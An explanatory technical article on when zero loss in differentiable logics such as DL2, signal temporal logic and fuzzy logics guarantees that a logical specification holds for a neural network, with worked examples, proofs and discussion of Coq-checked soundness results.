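# When does zero loss mean a logical specification is satisfied?

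## What does it mean for a loss to be sound for a specification?

A neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The function depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good weights. Engineers usually collect example inputs with the outputs they want, define a loss (a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the wanted ones), and adjust the weights until the loss is small.

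People training a neural network often know a rule that it should obey even on inputs the training examples don't cover. A common one for image classifiers is robustness. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the requirement that whenever an input lies within a distance ε of some reference input, the network's output must lie within δ of its output at the reference. For example, changing one pixel in a picture of a cat should not make the network classify it as a lorry. A rule like this, written as a logical formula, is a specification, and it is either true or false of a given network. Most networks fail to learn such properties from data, and Ślusarz and colleagues regard this as the biggest obstacle to verification, which means proving that a trained network meets its specification.

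One remedy is to turn the specification itself into a loss and train on that as well. A differentiable logic does this with a language for writing formulas and a translation that turns each formula into a function with usable gradients. The method depends on how the loss relates to the formula, in particular whether the formula holds when the loss is zero.

### From a formula to a number

The smallest statement in a formula is an atom, usually a comparison between two numbers. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024), an atom compares a quantity the network computes with a constant. The connectives ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not") build larger formulas from atoms. For example, one formula in that paper joins two atoms with ∨ to require that a network's confidence in a class be at least 0.95 or at most 0.05.

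Now take a network with three outputs, y1, y2 and y3, and the formula

φ = (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3 ∨ y3 ≥ 3).

The Boolean meaning of φ is its ordinary true-or-false value, which we find by evaluating the atoms and then combining the results. Suppose the network outputs A = (2, 1, 1). The atom y1 ≤ 4 is true, but y2 ≥ 3 and y3 ≥ 3 are both false, so their disjunction is false and so is φ. The output B = (2, 2.95, 2.95) also makes φ false, although y2 and y3 miss the threshold of 3 by only 0.05 in B, compared with 2 in A. The Boolean value is useless as a training signal because it stays the same when an output makes progress towards the threshold, such as by rising from 1 to 1.1.

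*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that differentiable-logic methods share. The specification starts as a Boolean predicate on networks, which the logic translates into a real-valued function that estimates how true the specification is. Training then uses the gradient of this function, which gives the rate at which its value changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

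The translation is compositional, meaning that the value of a formula depends only on the values of its parts. Each atom gets a number from the gap between the two terms it compares. DL2 (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) turns t ≤ t′ into max(t − t′, 0), which is zero when the comparison holds and otherwise equals the excess. Each connective then has an arithmetic operation that combines the numbers below it. For φ this means three atom values, one operation for ∨ and one for ∧. The operations vary widely between logics. For "and", DL2 adds, one fuzzy logic takes the minimum and another multiplies. Compositionality also makes general proofs possible. To show that every formula has a property, it is enough to show that the atoms have it and that each connective preserves it. The proof of DL2's guarantee works this way.

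In practice, the logical loss is rarely used alone. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) defines the total loss as α times the ordinary data loss plus β times the value of the formula, with α and β between 0 and 1. Training therefore balances the specification against the data, and the soundness guarantee concerns only the logical term.

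### Which numbers count as true

Each differentiable logic has its own truth domain, which is the set of numbers it uses as values. Some value or range in that domain stands for "true".

| Logic | Values | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2, as published | [0, ∞) | 0 | anything above 0 |
| DL2, in the Rocq papers | (−∞, 0] | 0 | anything below 0 |
| Fuzzy logics | [0, 1] | 1 | 0, with degrees of truth in between |
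| Signal temporal logic (STL) | all real numbers | positive | negative |

DL2's value is already a loss, so smaller is better. Fuzzy logics allow statements to be partly true, and a larger value means truer. STL, a language for requirements on signals that change over time, gives a signed margin that is positive when the formula holds with room to spare. Zero loss therefore corresponds to the value reaching 1 in fuzzy logics and turning positive in STL. A fuzzy truth value v can be converted to the loss 1 − v. STL values are harder to convert because they have no upper bound, and Slusarz and colleagues note that they would need rescaling before anyone adds them to a data loss.

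The domain also limits what a logic can express. Negation in STL flips the sign of the value. In DL2, true is a single point and false is everything else, so no simple operation swaps them, and DL2 has to rewrite a negated formula until negation applies only to comparisons.

The direction of the scale is easy to get wrong, and the DL2 paper seems to do so in one example. Fischer and colleagues criticise an earlier system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, for its handling of the requirement that a pair of numbers x equal (1, 1). They give the loss as max(x0 + x1 − 1, 0) and observe that its gradient is zero at x = (0.2, 0.2), so optimisation cannot move from there although x violates the requirement. But this expression equals 1 at (1, 1), where the requirement is satisfied, and 0 at (0.2, 0.2), so it looks like a truth value to maximise, not a loss to minimise. The criticism of the flat gradient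 holds on either reading, but if the expression is a truth value, zero means that the requirement is violated.

The table has a second row because DL2's values run from −∞ up to 0 in two papers, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Both check differentiable logics in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant, which is software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The 2026 paper explains that the range is reversed for consistency, so that the greatest value means true in every logic. The reversal is harmless, and addition still works for "and", but the formula for "or" changes. DL2 uses multiplication for "or", and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the Rocq version adds a minus sign to keep the result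 in the domain.

### Soundness, completeness and adequacy

V(φ, y) is the number that a logic assigns to a formula φ at a network output y. T is the set of values that count as true, which is {0} for DL2, {1} for a fuzzy logic, and the positive numbers for STL.

- **Soundness:** for every φ and y, if V(φ, y) is in T, then φ is true of y.
- **Completeness:** for every φ and y, if φ is true of y, then V(φ, y) is in T.
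- **Adequacy:** both hold, so V(φ, y) is in T exactly when φ is true of y.

The definition covers every formula, so a logic that handles φ correctly at every output is still unsound if it gives even one other formula full truth when that formula is false. Łukasiewicz's fuzzy logic fails in this way.

In the running example, a sound loss cannot give A or B a value in T. A complete loss must give a value in T to an output such as (2, 3, 1), which satisfies φ through y2.

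When a loss is not sound, training can stop at an output that violates the specification. A non-negative loss is at its minimum wherever it is zero, so its gradient there, if it exists, is also zero. The logical term then has no effect on the weight updates, even if the formula φ is false at that point. Evaluating φ directly on the final output would reveal the violation and takes little compute, since it involves only a few comparisons, but it would not help the optimiser correct it.

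DL2 also lets users pose queries, such as asking for an image within a set distance of a given deer photograph that the classifier labels a truck. The system minimises the query's loss until it reaches zero or time runs out. If the translation were unsound, the loss could be zero for an image that does not meet the query, and the system could return that image as the answer. If it were incomplete, the loss could stay above zero for a correct image, so the system could run to the time limit despite having found one.

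If a loss is not complete, it can stay positive even when the network already meets the specification. The optimiser then keeps changing the weights, which may worsen the fit to the data, and zero loss can't be used as the signal to stop training. Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022) found something close to this in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, where they trained a network to produce movement trajectories under logical constraints such as avoiding a ball. In most of their tests the constraints held, yet the constraint losses were not zero. They expected a smaller value of γ, the parameter of their smoothed operators, to reduce the losses further. They also attributed some slight violations to the competing loss for imitating the example trajectory, so smoothing was not the only factor.

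DL2's training procedure also relies on adequacy. To train on a rule φ that must hold for all inputs in some region, Fischer and colleagues first search the region for an input that breaks the rule, by minimising the loss of its negation, ¬φ. Soundness for ¬φ means that any input with zero loss is a counterexample. Completeness means that every counterexample has zero loss, so the lowest point of the loss is the right place to look. A practical search may not find that point.

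Adequacy does not guarantee that a loss can guide training. Fischer and colleagues credit two key properties of their loss with together making training possible: it is zero exactly when the constraints hold, and it is differentiable almost everywhere. A loss that is 0 when φ is true and 1 when φ is false has both properties. But it gives A and B the same value, and its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so it gives them no direction to move in. DL2 does much better on φ because of the particular formulas it uses, not because it is adequate.

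### Four versions of the guarantee

Researchers have stated the link between a loss's value and a formula's truth in several ways, and they use the word "soundness" inconsistently. The DL2 paper gives the plainest version, that the loss is zero if and only if the formula is satisfied in the ordinary sense, which is adequacy.

Slusarz and colleagues (2022) generalised it to other logics. They split a logic's domain into a part that means true and a part that means false, and define a logic as sound when a formula's value lies in the true part if and only if the formula is true. They call this soundness and say they left completeness for future work, but the "if and only if" covers both. When they apply the definition to fuzzy logic, they ask whether the formula has "absolute truth" in a fuzzy interpretation, with value 1 on both sides, rather than whether it is true in the Boolean sense. This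 guarantee can hold without establishing whether the actual comparisons are true, which is what a user of a safety specification cares about.

In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues reported that the field had no agreed way of stating soundness, and that STL was introduced without a soundness statement. Their own definition goes in one direction, from a formula's value to its Boolean truth. If the value equals that of True, the formula is Boolean-true, and if it equals that of False, the formula is Boolean-false. The second condition resembles a weak form of completeness, because it prevents a true formula from getting the worst possible score but doesn't require it to get the best.

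How strict this definition is depends on the values chosen for True and False. In the fuzzy logics these are 1 and 0, and formulas can take both values. For STL, the 2024 paper lists +∞ and −∞. Comparisons between finite numbers, and combinations of them, never have infinite values, so taken literally the condition holds vacuously for a formula like φ. In DL2 False is −∞, so the False half of the condition is vacuous too. For these two logics, the 2026 paper replaces the infinite endpoints with intervals (it keeps them for a limiting version of STL). In STL, positive values then count as true and negative values as false. This is much closer to how people would use the logic, although it leaves the value 0 unassigned.

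In their 2026 paper, Affeldt and colleagues also rename the property "adequacy relative to Boolean logic" and mention that machine-learning papers sometimes call it "soundness". They class DL2 as adequate and Łukasiewicz's logic as not adequate. They leave a general treatment for later because adding comparisons between real numbers to a fuzzy logic affects the result in ways that need separate work.

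Even "adequacy" is not a settled term. Capucci and colleagues replace "zero" with "low" because, they argue, losses in real training never reach exactly zero. Under their definition, a low loss should guarantee satisfaction, and a satisfying network should have a low loss. The companion paper, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), uses "logical adequacy" to mean that the connectives keep most of the familiar algebraic laws of classical and linear logic.

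### Soundness of a proof calculus

The 2026 Rocq paper uses "sound" in an older sense from logic. A proof calculus is a set of rules for deriving statements from other statements by their form alone. Affeldt and colleagues study calculi whose statements are sequents, written q ⊢ p and read roughly as "p follows from q". Such a calculus is sound when every sequent its rules derive holds under the logic's numerical interpretation. For a single q and p in a fuzzy logic, this means that whenever the rules derive q ⊢ p, the value of q is at most the value of p.

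That condition compares one fuzzy value with another, whereas adequacy compares a fuzzy value with a Boolean one, so a logic can satisfy one condition and not the other. Affeldt and colleagues verify in Rocq that the calculus for Łukasiewicz logic is sound, but the same paper lists the logic as not adequate. The soundness theorem is about derivations, so it does not imply that a truth value of 1 certifies a network's output.

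## Why is DL2's loss zero exactly when the formula holds?

DL2's losses are never negative, and DL2 adds them for "and" and multiplies them for "or". The guarantee follows because a sum of nonnegative losses is zero only when all of them are zero, while a product is zero whenever at least one of them is, and only then. Fischer and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem: L(φ) = 0 if and only if φ holds, where L(φ) is the loss that DL2 assigns to φ. Their short justification is that it holds by construction. That is fair for most of the language, but strict inequality and negation need special handling, and the guarantee fails for the implication added in the 2026 Rocq version of DL2.

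### The translation

An atom in DL2 compares two terms. A term can be a constant, an output of the network, or any other real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere, such as the sum of several output probabilities. Terms enter the loss unchanged. In the table below, ξ is a positive constant, and [a = b] equals 1 when a and b are equal and 0 otherwise.

| Formula | DL2 loss |
|---|---|
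| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | ξ · [a = b] |
| a = b | max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0) |
| a < b | max(a − b, 0) + ξ · [a = b] |
| φ ∧ ψ | L(φ) + L(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | L(φ) · L(ψ) |

Of the comparisons, DL2 defines only ≤ and ≠ directly. It rewrites a = b as (a ≤ b) ∧ (b ≤ a) and a < b as (a ≤ b) ∧ (a ≠ b), and the rule for "and" then produces the sums in the table. The loss for a = b is the distance between a and b. In one of Fischer and colleagues' examples, a network that generates galaxy images must preserve flux, meaning that its input values and output values must have the same sum. The loss is the absolute difference between the two sums.

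For the running example φ = (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3 ∨ y3 ≥ 3), the loss is

L(φ) = max(y1 − 4, 0) + max(3 − y2, 0) · max(3 − y3, 0).

At A = (2, 1, 1), the atom y1 ≤ 4 holds and contributes 0, and the other two atoms each have loss 2, so the total is 0 + 2 · 2 = 4. At B = (2, 2.95, 2.95), the total is 0 + 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.0025. Both losses are positive because φ is false at both points. The loss is smaller at B, which is closer to satisfying φ, whereas the Boolean value is the same at both. At (2, 3, 1), which satisfies φ through y2, the loss is 0 + 0 · 2 = 0.

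The loss also has a useful gradient. Near A, it falls at a rate of 2 for each unit that y2 or y3 rises. If both rise from 1 to 1.2, the loss drops from 4 to 1.8 · 1.8 = 3.24. The slope in one factor of a product is the value of the other factor, so the gradient is larger for the disjunct that is closer to true. At (2, 2.9, 1), the slope is −2 in y2 and only −0.1 in y3, so gradient descent mostly raises y2, which needs to rise by only 0.1. The losses of conjuncts are added, so each has a slope of 1 in the total regardless of the others, and every violated conjunct contributes to the gradient.

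The product can still have zero gradient when the formula is false. Fischer and colleagues use a constraint under which the total probability p of a group of classes must be either very small or very large, written p < ε ∨ p > 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the loss for p between the two thresholds is (p − 0.05) · (0.95 − p). At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.2025, which is positive, as it should be when the formula is false, but its slope is zero because the two factors are equal and change at opposite rates. This point is a maximum, so any small disturbance lets gradient descent move away from it.

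### The proof

The proof starts with formulas that contain no negation. For these, it must show that L(φ) is never negative and that L(φ) is zero exactly when φ is true. The second part depends on the first.

The loss for the atom a ≤ b is max(a − b, 0), which is never negative and equals 0 exactly when a ≤ b. The loss for a ≠ b is ξ · [a = b], which is either 0 or ξ. Since ξ is positive, this loss is 0 exactly when a and b differ.

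**Conjunction.** Suppose the claim holds for ψ and χ. Both losses are then non-negative, so their sum, which is the loss of ψ ∧ χ, is also non-negative. It is 0 exactly when both losses are 0, which by assumption happens exactly when both formulas are true.

**Disjunction.** The product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, and it is 0 exactly when at least one of them is 0. By assumption, this happens exactly when ψ or χ is true.

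The claim holds for every negation-free formula because each one consists of atoms joined by finitely many connectives. Equality and strict inequality need no separate steps because DL2 rewrites them as conjunctions.

The argument relies on the facts that a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero, and that a product is zero only if at least one factor is zero. The first fact fails if negative numbers are allowed. Suppose DL2 used the signed gap a − b instead of max(a − b, 0), and take the formula (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3) at y1 = 3 and y2 = 2. The gaps are −1 and 1, so the loss would be zero even though y2 is too small. Replacing negative gaps with zero prevents a requirement that is met with room to spare from cancelling out a violation of another.

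The proof works for many choices of loss. Fischer and colleagues note that other choices for a ≤ b are possible, and any non-negative function that is zero exactly when a ≤ b would do, such as the square of the excess. The proof would also work if "and" took the larger loss and "or" took the smaller. The theorem fixes only where the loss is zero, so two logically equivalent formulas can have quite different losses elsewhere. At A, for example, φ ∧ φ has loss 8 and φ ∨ φ has loss 16.

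Fischer and colleagues use this freedom in their query system. A common constraint requires the largest change to any pixel to stay below a bound. If this constraint is written as a single atom, the loss depends only on the most changed pixel, so only that pixel gets a gradient. They replace the atom with a conjunction with one atom per pixel. If three pixels have changed by 30, 28 and 3 and the bound is 25, the single atom has loss 5, while the conjunction has loss 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 and a gradient for both pixels that exceed the bound. Both losses are zero for exactly the same images, but Fischer and colleagues report that the conjunction makes optimisation much faster.

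The theorem has two limits. It applies to exact real numbers, whereas in floating-point arithmetic a product of two tiny positive factors can round to zero. It also covers one evaluation of the formula at a time, at particular inputs and weights. DL2's constraint language has no symbol for "for every input", so checking a rule that must hold throughout a region also depends on the search for counterexamples.

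### The price of strict inequality

DL2 gives the atom y < 4 the loss max(y − 4, 0) + ξ · [y = 4]. With ξ = 1, the loss is 0 at y = 3.99, 1 at y = 4, and 0.01 at y = 4.01. The loss has an isolated spike at y = 4, where the two sides are equal.

The spike is there because y = 4 violates y < 4, yet max(y − 4, 0) is zero at that point. This can matter in practice. In DL2's query language, the condition that a classifier assigns an image to class 9 is a conjunction of strict comparisons, each requiring one of the other classes to have a lower probability than class 9. If a classifier gives all ten classes the same probability, every comparison is violated, but without the ξ terms each would have loss zero, and the image would satisfy the corresponding condition for every class. The ξ terms add ξ for each of the nine violated comparisons, so the loss is 9ξ.

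Any loss that is zero exactly when y < 4 holds must be discontinuous at y = 4. Completeness requires the loss to be 0 for every y below 4. If the loss were continuous, it would also be 0 at y = 4, where the atom is false, so it would be unsound. By the same argument, no logic in which truth is the single value zero and the loss is continuous in the terms can be both sound and complete for strict inequalities. Replacing y < 4 with y ≤ 3.99 gives a continuous loss, and zero loss still implies y < 4. But values such as 3.995 satisfy the strict inequality and get a positive loss, so the loss is no longer complete for y < 4.

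The ξ term also contributes nothing to training. It is constantly zero away from y = 4 and has no derivative at y = 4. For an atom of the form a ≠ b, the ξ term is the entire loss, so the loss is flat, with one value when the atom is true and another when it is false. If two terms are equal over a whole region of weights, the indicator is constant there and its gradient is zero. This can happen with a ReLU, a common network unit that outputs max(z, 0). Suppose the specification requires the unit's output to be above 0, and z is negative. The loss is ξ, which is correctly positive, but small changes to the weights don't change it, so training gets no signal.

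The damage is usually small, since exact ties are rare and almost any change to the weights breaks them. Their rarity also means that a violation at a single point does not change an average over a continuous range of inputs. The theorem holds for every positive ξ, however small, so ξ affects the size of the loss at a tie but not which outputs have zero loss.

### Why DL2 has to rewrite negation

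A compositional rule for negation would compute L(¬ψ) from L(ψ) alone. To be adequate, it would have to return a positive constant when L(ψ) is 0, since ψ is then true, and 0 when L(ψ) is positive, since ψ is then false. This is the ξ indicator again, and it is nearly useless because its gradient is 0 wherever it exists.

The underlying trouble is that DL2's loss discards information about true formulas. The atom y1 ≤ 4 has loss 0 at y1 = 4 and also at y1 = −100. To make the atom false, y1 must rise by just over 0 in one case and by just over 104 in the other, and nobody can recover that difference from the number 0. DL2 gets around this by pushing negation down until it reaches the atoms, where both terms are still available. It applies these rewriting rules before it computes any loss:

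- ¬(a ≤ b) becomes b < a, and ¬(a < b) becomes b ≤ a.
- ¬(a = b) becomes a ≠ b, and ¬(a ≠ b) becomes a = b.
- ¬(ψ ∧ χ) becomes ¬ψ ∨ ¬χ, and ¬(ψ ∨ χ) becomes ¬ψ ∧ ¬χ.
- ¬¬ψ becomes ψ.

Each rule replaces a formula with a logically equivalent one and either removes a negation or moves it onto shorter formulas. The rewriting must therefore end, leaving an equivalent formula without negation. The proof above applies to that formula, so the theorem holds for the whole language.

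For the running example, ¬φ becomes (4 < y1) ∨ (y2 < 3 ∧ y3 < 3). At A, the two strict comparisons on the right hold, so their losses sum to 0. The left side has loss 2, so the loss of ¬φ is 2 · 0 = 0, which is correct because ¬φ is true at A. At (2, 3.5, 1), where φ is true, the loss of ¬φ is 2 · (0.5 + 0) = 1. At (2, 3, 1), where φ is true but y2 is exactly at its bound, the loss of ¬φ is 2 · (ξ + 0) = 2ξ. Without the ξ term, φ and ¬φ would both have zero loss there, which is a contradiction. Negating a non-strict inequality always produces a strict one, so any logic with ≤ and negation has to handle ties.

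DL2 handles implication through the same rewriting, reading ψ ⇒ χ as ¬ψ ∨ χ. Fischer and colleagues work through a robustness rule: if an input z lies within distance ε of a training image x, then the network's score for the correct class at z must exceed δ. The negation, which the search for counterexamples uses, requires that z lie within ε of x and that the score be at most δ. Its loss is the sum

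max(‖x − z‖∞ − ε, 0) + max(score − δ, 0),

where ‖x − z‖∞ is the largest difference in any one pixel. The loss has the right zeros, but Fischer and colleagues report that it is hard to minimise because its two terms differ in magnitude, and gradient methods greedily reduce only one of them. They take the distance condition out of the formula and enforce it by projection, moving z back into the allowed region after each step. This is projected gradient descent (PGD). The guarantee survives the change, because the projection enforces the part that they removed and the theorem covers the part that remains.

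DL2 also passes simple bounds on query variables to the optimiser instead of including them in the loss. Requiring every pixel of a small colour image to lie between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 atoms. In the paper's deer query, passing those bounds to the optimiser leaves a loss with 11 terms.

### An implication that breaks the guarantee

The 2026 Rocq formalisation treats implication differently. Affeldt and colleagues wanted a set of proof rules for DL2, and an implication that exists only as a rewriting into other connectives did not fit their framework. So they added a new connective, with the value

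p ⇒ q = −max(p − q, 0),

where p and q now stand for the values of the two formulas on the reversed scale, on which 0 is true and negative numbers are false. They chose this formula to satisfy a law called residuation: p + r ≤ q holds exactly when r ≤ (p ⇒ q). In other words, the value of p ⇒ q is the largest value r in the domain for which p + r does not exceed q. This is the standard way to define implication in the algebra of fuzzy and related logics, and their rules for deriving sequents rely on it.

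The new implication is 0 exactly when p ≤ q, that is, when p is at least as false as q. It agrees with ordinary implication in three of the four cases. If q is true, the result is 0 whether or not p is true. If p is true and q is false, the result is q, which is negative. The two implications can differ only when both p and q are false. Ordinary implication is then true, but the new one is 0 only if p ≤ q. With p = −1 and q = −2 it gives −1, so a true implication counts as false.

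For a single implication between two formulas that the logic already handles correctly, only completeness fails: zero loss still means the implication holds, but a true implication can have nonzero loss. Suppose the robustness rule is "if the input is within ε, the output deviates by at most δ", and that the input is 0.1 beyond ε while the output deviation exceeds δ by 0.3. The rule is true because the input is not within ε, but its value is −max(−0.1 + 0.3, 0) = −0.2, so training would penalise the network. This case never arises in a search confined to inputs within ε.

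Nesting implications turns the failure into unsoundness, because a false formula can then get the best possible value, 0. For example, when p = −1, q = −2 and r = −1 in (p ⇒ q) ⇒ r, the inner implication has the value −max(−1 + 2, 0) = −1. The outer one then has the value −max(−1 + 1, 0) = 0, which means full truth. But p, q and r are all false, so in ordinary logic p ⇒ q is true and (p ⇒ q) ⇒ r is false.

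These values occur, for example, when p is y1 ≤ 4, q is y2 ≥ 3 and r is y3 ≥ 3, at the output (5, 1, 2). At (5, 1, 2.5) the value of r is −0.5 and the result is again 0, and it remains 0 under any small change to the three outputs. Training on this formula could therefore settle in a region of outputs that violate it, where the loss and its gradient are both zero. The original DL2 rewrites the formula as (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ r, which correctly gives a positive loss at (5, 1, 2), namely (1 + 0) · 1 = 1.

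The counterexample shows that adequacy can't extend to every formula in Affeldt and colleagues' language for DL2, but it doesn't refute a published theorem. They class DL2 as adequate without proving it or saying which connectives they mean, and the theorem they prove is about their proof rules, for which the residuated implication is the right choice. The other connectives in the language don't cause this problem. Besides the sum and the product, they include a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or", and both pass the zero test on the reversed scale.

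### What Coq has checked

Affeldt and colleagues proved the machine-checked version of the zero-loss guarantee in their earlier formalisation of 2024, as a soundness result for the negation-free fragment of DL2. Their formal language contains the constants True and False, the comparisons ≤ and =, and "and" and "or" over any number of formulas. The value of a = b is minus the distance between a and b, which matches the original loss with its sign reversed.

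The proof that a value of 0 implies a true formula therefore covers the core of the theorem, the facts about sums and products. The False half of the definition is vacuous when False is −∞. It covers the converse only if any negative value counts as false, because it then becomes "a negative value implies a false formula", which is equivalent to completeness.

The checked fragment has no ≠, no < and no implication, so the machine-checked result does not cover the ξ term, the rewriting of negation or the discontinuity at ties. The evidence for those is the short argument on paper, which is elementary, and there is little reason to doubt it. Still, the 2024 paper gives a reason to check such steps by machine. Its authors had earlier tried to prove a different logic sound by analogy with similar ones, and they noticed that it was unsound only when they formalised the proof in Coq.

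When Affeldt and colleagues restate DL2's original definition of strict inequality in the 2026 paper, they swap the two sides, giving r1 < r2 as (r2 ≤ r1) ∧ (r2 ≠ r1). Under that rule the true statement 1 < 2 would have a loss of 1, so an adequacy proof that included < would fail.

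## Which fuzzy logics give full truth only to true formulas?

With the definitions that Affeldt and colleagues checked in Coq in 2024, Gödel logic and product logic give full truth only to true formulas, but Łukasiewicz logic and Yager logic can also give it to false ones. The difference comes from how each logic computes "or". A fuzzy logic can give a false statement a value such as 0.5, and Łukasiewicz's "or" adds the values of its parts, so two false statements at 0.5 produce a disjunction with value 1. The result for Gödel and product logic also depends on how "not" and "implies" are defined, and the 2026 version of the same formalisation changes both definitions.

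### Four versions of "and" and "or"

In the table below, x and y are the truth values of two subformulas, both between 0 and 1. Yager logic has a positive exponent p, which the user chooses.

| Logic | x ∧ y | x ∨ y | ¬x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 − x |
| Product | x · y | x + y − xy | 1 − x |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(x + y, 1) | 1 − x |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − x)^p + (1 − y)^p)^(1/p), 0) | min((x^p + y^p)^(1/p), 1) | 1 − x |

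In Gödel logic, the truth value of an "and" is the lowest truth value among its parts. Product logic uses the formulas for the probabilities of independent events. Its "and" is x · y, the chance that both happen, and its "or" is x + y − xy, the chance that at least one does. Łukasiewicz's "and" adds up how far each part falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1. Yager logic is a family with a parameter p that equals Łukasiewicz logic at p = 1 and approaches Gödel logic as p grows.

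If x and y are each 0 or 1, all four rows reproduce the ordinary truth tables. For example, Łukasiewicz's "and" gives max(1 + 1 − 1, 0) = 1 for two true parts and 0 in the other three cases. All four logics would therefore be adequate if atoms had only those two values, and the problems come from values in between. Fuzzy logics allow those values because atoms limited to 0 and 1 have no useful gradient.

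### A truth value for a comparison

Classical fuzzy logic starts from statements that already have a truth value and has no rule for y2 ≥ 3. Affeldt and colleagues use a single rule for all four logics, because the rule only has to fit the shared range from 0 to 1. The value of a ≤ b is

max(1 − max((a − b)/|a + b|, 0), 0).

The fraction is the excess of a over b relative to the size of a + b. The inner maximum replaces a negative fraction with 0, and the outer one keeps the result from falling below 0. If a + b = 0, the fraction is undefined, and the value is 1 when a ≤ b and 0 otherwise. Equality works the same way, with the absolute difference as the numerator. For example, 3 ≤ 1 has the value 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and 5 ≤ 3 has the value 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

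The value is 1 exactly when a ≤ b, which is what matters for soundness. It is 0 only if a − b is at least |a + b|, which for a > b happens only if b ≤ 0 ≤ a. A false comparison between two positive numbers therefore always has a value above 0. For example, 100 ≤ 1 gets about 0.02.

Dividing by |a + b| gives 3 ≤ 1 and 300 ≤ 100 the same value, 0.5. Adding 100 to both sides of 3 ≤ 1 gives the equivalent claim 103 ≤ 101, but raises the value to 0.99. The atom y2 ≥ 3 has the value 0 whenever y2 ≤ 0, so a network whose output starts out negative gets no gradient from it. Soundness still holds, because every false atom has a value below 1.

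### Partial truths that add up to 1

The running example φ = (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3 ∨ y3 ≥ 3) is false at A = (2, 1, 1), but Łukasiewicz logic gives it full truth there. The atom y1 ≤ 4 holds and gets 1. The atoms y2 ≥ 3 and y3 ≥ 3 are both false, and each gets 0.5. The "or" of those two is 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 in product logic and min(0.5 + 0.5, 1) = 1 in Łukasiewicz logic. These are also the values of φ, because "and" with 1 leaves the other value unchanged in every row of the table.

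Yager logic with p = 2 gives √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71 at A, which is correctly below 1. It fails a little closer to the threshold, at (2, 2, 2), where the two atoms have the value 0.8. There, √(0.64 + 0.64) is about 1.13, which Yager logic caps at 1, so the false formula gets full truth.

| Output | φ | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz | Yager, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | false | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.71 |
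| (2, 2, 2) | false | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 3, 1) | true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No finite exponent p fixes this. If two atoms have the same value v, their "or" gets full truth whenever 2v^p ≥ 1, and for any p, some values of v below 1 meet that condition. A larger p only narrows the range of such values. At B = (2, 2.95, 2.95), the two atoms are at about 0.992, and φ gets full truth for every exponent up to about 82.

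In Łukasiewicz logic, a disjunction of n false atoms, each with value v, gets full truth once n · v reaches 1, so longer disjunctions can be fully true with lower atom values. Suppose a specification for a classifier with ten classes requires that some class have a probability of at least 0.9. This is a disjunction of ten atoms, one per class. If the classifier gives every class 0.1, each atom is 0.9 ≤ 0.1 and gets 1 − 0.8/1 = 0.2. The sum is 2, so Łukasiewicz logic counts the requirement as fully met, even though every class is far below 0.9. Small changes to the outputs leave the sum well above 1, so the gradient is zero and training would stop there. On the same output, Gödel logic gives 0.2 and product logic gives 0.89.

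Affeldt and colleagues had wrongly taken Yager's logic to be sound before they turned to Coq. They had overlooked that it generalises Łukasiewicz logic, which logicians already knew to be unsound.

### Why Gödel and product logic pass

The proof has the same shape as DL2's, with one complication. Negation turns a value of 0 into a value of 1, so it isn't enough to know what a value of 1 means. The proof has to establish two claims together, for every formula:

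- If the value is 1, the formula is true.
- If the value is 0, the formula is false.

**Atoms.** A comparison has the value 1 exactly when it holds. This gives both claims, because a comparison with the value 0 doesn't have the value 1 and so is false.

**Negation.** Let x be the value of ψ, so ¬ψ has value 1 − x. If 1 − x = 1, then x = 0, so ψ is false and ¬ψ is true. If 1 − x = 0, then x = 1, so ψ is true and ¬ψ is false. The first case uses the claim about value 0 for ψ, and the second uses the claim about value 1.

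**Conjunction.** Since x and y are at most 1, min(x, y) and x · y are 1 only if x and y are both 1. Then both parts are true, and so is the conjunction. Min(x, y) and x · y are 0 only if x or y is 0. Then at least one part is false, and so is the conjunction.

**Disjunction.** In Gödel logic, max(x, y) is 1 only if x or y is 1, and it is 0 only if both are 0. In product logic, disjunction is x + y − xy, which equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). This is 1 only if (1 − x)(1 − y) is 0, which requires x = 1 or y = 1. It is 0 only if (1 − x)(1 − y) is 1, which requires x = y = 0.

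The argument fails for Łukasiewicz logic at disjunction, where x = y = 0.5 gives 1, and at conjunction, where x = y = 0.5 gives 0. The failure at conjunction matters too, because a true formula can have the value 0.5. For example, ¬(3 ≤ 1) ∧ ¬(3 ≤ 1) is true, but Łukasiewicz logic gives it 0.

Affeldt and colleagues checked the theorem in Coq for Gödel and product logic, including formulas with comparisons and negation. For DL2, they had to exclude negation. Ślusarz and colleagues had already proved a version for Gödel logic on paper. Their version relates the value 1 to provability in a standard proof system instead of Boolean truth. Provability and truth agree for formulas without quantifiers, because Ślusarz and colleagues assume an oracle that settles every comparison between numbers.

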